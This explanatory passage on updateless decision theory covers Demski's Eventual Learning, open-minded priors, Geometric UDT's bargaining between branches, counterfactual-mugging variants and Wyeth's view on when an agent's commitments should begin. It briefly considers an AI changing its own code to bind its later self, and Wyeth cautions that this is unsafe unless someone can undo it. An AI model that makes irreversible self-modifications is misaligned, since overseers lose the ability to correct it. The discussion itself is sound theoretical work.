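Demski's Eventual Learning criterion is meant to show that an updateless agent can fail to learn, although we assume it has learned whenever we describe a problem and ask what it would do. Demski does not claim that rational agents must satisfy the criterion, and leaves open whether a prior could be broad enough to learn from and still allow an ordinary updateless agent to satisfy it. Such a prior would have to limit how long one branch can keep depending on another. A bounded agent might have such a limit anyway, because it can believe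 in only finitely many of these connections at a time.

Replying to the post in December 2025, Vanessa Kosoy agreed that an agent cannot be perfectly updateless and also learn. She compared this to the problem of irreversible mistakes, where an agent must rely on its prior to avoid traps and so cannot discover every opportunity. She thinks agents should be updateless about physics and learn about logic. She believes that a condition she has proposed for such agents implies something like Eventual Learning, but she has not proved it.

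### Doubting one's own prior

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* includes an argument with an imagined orthodox Bayesian. The Bayesian says that an updateless agent departs from ordinary behaviour only when it has a good reason, and that Eventual Learning would make it ignore that reason. Demski answers that a reason according to the prior is a good reason only if the prior is good, which we assume in a thought experiment.

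The Bayesian replies that an agent must trust its prior, which is the most accurate description of the world it can give. In support, the Bayesian cites the philosopher Ben Levinstein's work on agents that judge beliefs by their expected usefulness for later decisions. Such an agent expects its own beliefs to be the most useful. For instance, someone who thinks rain is 70 per cent likely won't expect to make better decisions by assuming it is 40 per cent likely.

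But this applies only to alternative beliefs that the agent can write out in full. Because Bob has seen the forecast, Alice can think his probability of rain is better than hers without knowing what it is. If she trusts him completely and learns that his probability is *y*, she will adopt *y* as her own. Agents can trust their later selves in the same way.

The Bayesian points out that Alice would then be updating in the ordinary way, with no need to change her prior. Demski replies that Alice would first have to consider all the beliefs Bob might turn out to have. She may not be able to do this if his beliefs are at least as complex as hers.

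Demski then supposes that people know exactly what they value, can build an updateless AI to pursue it, and only have to choose its prior. The Bayesian would give it the human prior. With a broader prior, the AI might make sacrifices for worlds that people don't believe in. If the prior contained too much knowledge, the AI might refuse to trade between branches when people would endorse the trade.

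But nobody can write down the human prior. Suppose people have narrowed it down to two candidates and expect the AI to work out which is right. An AI that stayed updateless about which is right, and gave each candidate equal weight, might cause what people would regard as a catastrophe. Even the Bayesian wants this AI to update. Demski argues that people are in the same position, because they are still finding out which prior they endorse.

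Demski takes the term "open-minded" from Macé and colleagues. One of them commented that their proposal had always allowed an agent to revise its prior by reflecting on how priors should be set, as well as by thinking of new possibilities.

It is hard to say what makes a prior worth endorsing. Accuracy alone isn't enough, because the most accurate belief about Omega's coin is that it lands on tails, and an agent with that prior would never pay. Demski suggests treating a toss as fair if it fits naturally into a series that comes up heads about half the time and has no other pattern the agent could exploit.

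### When an updateless AI ignores what it finds out

A commenter doubted that the AI in this argument needed to update. Suppose there are two envelopes. One contains $100, opening the other loses $10,000, and a long calculation shows which is which. An updateless AI can adopt the policy of doing the calculation and opening the one with the $100.

Demski replied with an example that reappears in *Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025). An AI gives equal odds to being in the puppy world, where people value puppies, and the rainbow world, where they value rainbows. It will learn which world it is in within seconds of being switched on, and it can fill that world with either puppies or rainbows. Rainbows are worth 100 in the rainbow world, puppies are worth 90 in the puppy world, and the wrong choice is worth nothing.

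In the simple version, people care only about their own world. In the other version, people who value puppies also want the AI to make puppies in the rainbow world, and people who value rainbows also want it to make rainbows in the puppy world. The table gives the expected utility of each policy under the prior.

| Policy | People care only about their own world | People care about both worlds |
|---|---|---|
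| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people in each world value | 95 | 95 |
| Make the opposite | 0 | 95 |

In the simple version, the updateless AI makes what people value, as the commenter expected. In the other version, it makes rainbows even after learning that people value puppies.

Diffractor discovered this effect and named such values "nosy neighbors". They can make sense even though only one of the worlds is real, because someone in the puppy world could run a detailed simulation of the rainbow world and care what happens in it. People who care about mathematical structures for their own sake might have such values too.

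A commenter on *Geometric UDT* thought that the AI should then always make rainbows, because people don't mind which world gets what they value and rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski agreed that this would be right if the even odds best represented people's preferences. But if the odds express ignorance of what people value, the AI causes an avoidable catastrophe in the world where they value puppies.

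### Bargaining between branches

Scott Garrabrant and Diffractor both suggested to Demski that an updateless agent could choose its policy as if its possible branches were bargaining with each other. No branch could then outweigh the others just because its reward was large enough. Demski illustrates this with a shorter version of the repeated mugging, in which Omega visits five times and the agent starts with $500. The agent chooses the policy that maximizes the product of its final wealth in the two branches.

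| Payments after tails | Final wealth after heads | Final wealth after tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then stops. If it maximized its average wealth, it would pay all five times.

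This is the Nash bargaining solution if each branch would have $0 without a deal. But each would actually keep its $500. The tails branch would then get nothing in return for paying, so it would never agree to pay. Demski recognizes this and imagines that the branches might include some muggings in a larger bargain.

That would work if the branches had something to exchange, but in the ordinary mugging they don't. Suppose instead that Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had it landed the other way. Each branch then gains $9,900 if both agree to pay.

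*Geometric UDT* turns the idea into a definite rule. The agent divides its prior into hypotheses and works out what each would expect if the agent were updateful. It then chooses the policy that maximizes the product of the hypotheses' gains over that baseline:

(gain under hypothesis 1) × (gain under hypothesis 2) × …

In the puppy example where people care about both worlds, an updateful AI makes puppies in the puppy world and rainbows in the rainbow world. This policy's expected score is 90 under the puppy hypothesis and 100 under the rainbow hypothesis. No other policy raises one score without lowering the other, so the AI keeps to the updateful one. Under the original prior it scores 95 instead of 100, but people who value puppies get some puppies.

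Demski argues that this is better by people's true values, whatever they are. But the guarantee is only that people do at least as well as they would with an updateful AI. If they in fact value rainbows, an AI that always made rainbows would have given them 200.

The chosen policy also maximizes expected utility under some prior. Demski calls this the *fair* prior and calls the one that expresses the agent's beliefs the *honest* prior. In the puppy example, the puppy hypothesis has a probability of about 53 per cent under the fair prior, instead of 50. All four policies have the same expected utility under the fair prior, so the agent can follow the updateful one.

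*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) finds a similar result for statisticians who choose the method with the best worst case. Their later choices are consistent with their plan if they update a *least favourable* prior, which may differ from what they believe. That prior depends on the problem and the available methods. The fair prior also depends on the problem, so an agent cannot use the same one for every problem.

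The rule has another weakness. If two hypotheses assign exactly opposite values to outcomes, any gain under one is a loss under the other. The product is then zero at best, so the agent has no reason to prefer a plan that is better under every other hypothesis. With a broad enough set of hypotheses, each might have such an opposite. Demski suggests that the agent could instead satisfy a large coalition of hypotheses that almost certainly includes human values.

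The result also depends on how the agent divides its prior into hypotheses. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses in counterfactual mugging, paying gains $100 under one and loses $10 under the other, so the agent refuses. If the agent instead has a single hypothesis that the coin is fair, paying gains $45 on average, so the agent pays. The agent therefore has to decide which kinds of uncertainty to treat as disagreements between hypotheses before it can apply the rule.

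### Evidence about Omega's coin

An agent can sometimes correct its prior without losing anything in other branches. Demski and colleagues describe a counterfactual mugging with a biased coin, where every degree of bias is equally likely. Omega tosses the coin several times while the agent watches, then tosses it once more to decide the payoff. As before, Omega asks for $10 if that toss lands tails, and if it lands heads, Omega pays $100 if the agent would have paid after tails.

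Suppose first that Omega's prediction takes account of the tosses the agent actually saw. If the probability of tails, given those tosses, is *q*, paying is worth 100 − 110*q* dollars, as it was when the agent had partial knowledge of a digit of pi. The agent should therefore pay if *q* is below 10/11 and refuse if it is above. With 20 demonstration tosses, the figures are:

| Tails among the 20 tosses | Probability of tails on the next toss | Value of paying |
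|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | $45 |
| 18 | 86% | $5 |
| 19 | 91% | $0 |
| 20 | 95% | −$5 |

Here an updateless agent uses what it has seen and pays unless the coin has landed on tails every time (after 19 tails it is indifferent).

Now suppose that Omega ignores which tosses the agent actually saw. After heads, it considers all the demonstrations the agent might have seen before a toss of tails, and it pays $100 with the probability that the agent would have paid. If that probability is *r*, the agent's policy is worth

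½ × 100*r* − ½ × 10*r* = 45*r* dollars.

The agent should therefore make *r* as large as possible by paying no matter what the demonstration shows. It should ignore its evidence about the bias and treat the coin as fair, which it is on average. If it refused after 20 tails, it would lose about $4.09 on average, because when the final toss is tails, one in eleven demonstrations shows 20 tails.

An updateless agent should thus use later knowledge exactly where the predictor does, much as *Doubts about Updatelessness* recommends. More generally, according to Demski and colleagues, when an updateless agent's action barely affects the other branches or their probabilities, the agent behaves as if it had updated. They would like agents to treat poor early beliefs about mathematics the same way, but it isn't clear how.

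Suppose the agent has seen 20 tails and can't find out which kind of prediction Omega makes. By the agent's prior, a policy of refusing in this case saves about 24 cents if Omega uses the demonstration and costs $4.09 if it doesn't. The agent should therefore refuse only if it is more than about 94.5 per cent sure that Omega uses the demonstration. If the agent's prior is badly wrong about Omega, it will apply this rule wrongly.

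Under the rule, the agent still has to keep paying in the repeated mugging. Omega imagines what the agent would do after tails even when the coin has landed on heads. Since Omega does not use the result of the toss, the agent shouldn't either. Lizards who reward refusal whatever the agent sees on Earth also continue to influence its choice.

### Updating and the wish to bind oneself

Peter Hammond's result shows that an agent can update in ordinary decision trees without wanting to bind its later self. This contradicts the objection from Demski's imagined Bayesian that any agent that updates will want to do so. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) proves that an agent's preferences before and after a signal are dynamically consistent exactly when the agent updates in the standard way given some view of how the signals arise, even a mistaken one.

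An agent that follows the rule of using evidence only where the predictor uses it has no wish to bind its later self either. If Omega takes the demonstration into account, the earlier self already wants the later self to refuse after 20 tails. If Omega ignores it, the earlier self would pay up to $4.09 to prevent a refusal, but a later self that follows the rule will not refuse.

The objection does apply to Eventual Learning. In the repeated mugging, an agent that will stop after nine weeks gives up about $12.8 million over 50 years, as calculated from its prior. Before the toss, it would pay almost that much for a contract that forced it to continue. Demski answered in 2024 that nobody had proved that an updateless agent would choose not to modify itself. Demski and colleagues have since proved this for UDT 1.1 in a fair world, which weakens that answer. But their theorem holds even if the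 prior is bad, and Demski's main point was that an agent may have reason to doubt its prior.

A commenter argued that even an agent that never updates may want to bind itself. When a person decides how to program an AI, that decision may be correlated mainly with other people's decisions. If the AI makes the same choice a thousand years later with a computer the size of Jupiter, its decision may be correlated mainly with other AIs' decisions. The person might therefore prefer to make the choice now. Demski replied that any proof would need an assumption to rule this out. The commenter thought that was a large assumption to make in practice.

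Martín Soto objected that an agent cannot tell in general which updates are safe, because someone might punish it even for changing its mind about which prior to endorse. Demski was willing to assume that this doesn't happen, and suggested that an agent facing many offers could accept some and refuse the rest, which would give it part of the benefit of being updateless without sacrificing too much in any one branch. Soto replied that the agent would still face the same trade-off in each decision.

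The agent also has to decide how far back its commitments should reach. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (Wyeth, 2025) reports that updateless decision theorists disagree about this. Some would go back to before the agent existed, in case its creator predicted what it would do. Wyeth warns that this would greatly magnify any faults in the prior, because the agent would commit itself knowing nothing about its universe.

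Wyeth proposes instead that the agent choose its commitments by evidential decision theory, using everything it knows at the time, and then follow them without asking what a more ignorant self would have wanted. If it first hears of the repeated mugging after the coin has landed on tails, it refuses from the start. If it hears the terms before the toss, it commits to paying every week. An agent that can change its own code might make commitments as soon as it is created, when it knows almost nothing. Wyeth thinks it is unsafe to let a new agent change its own code unless someone can undo the changes and restart it.
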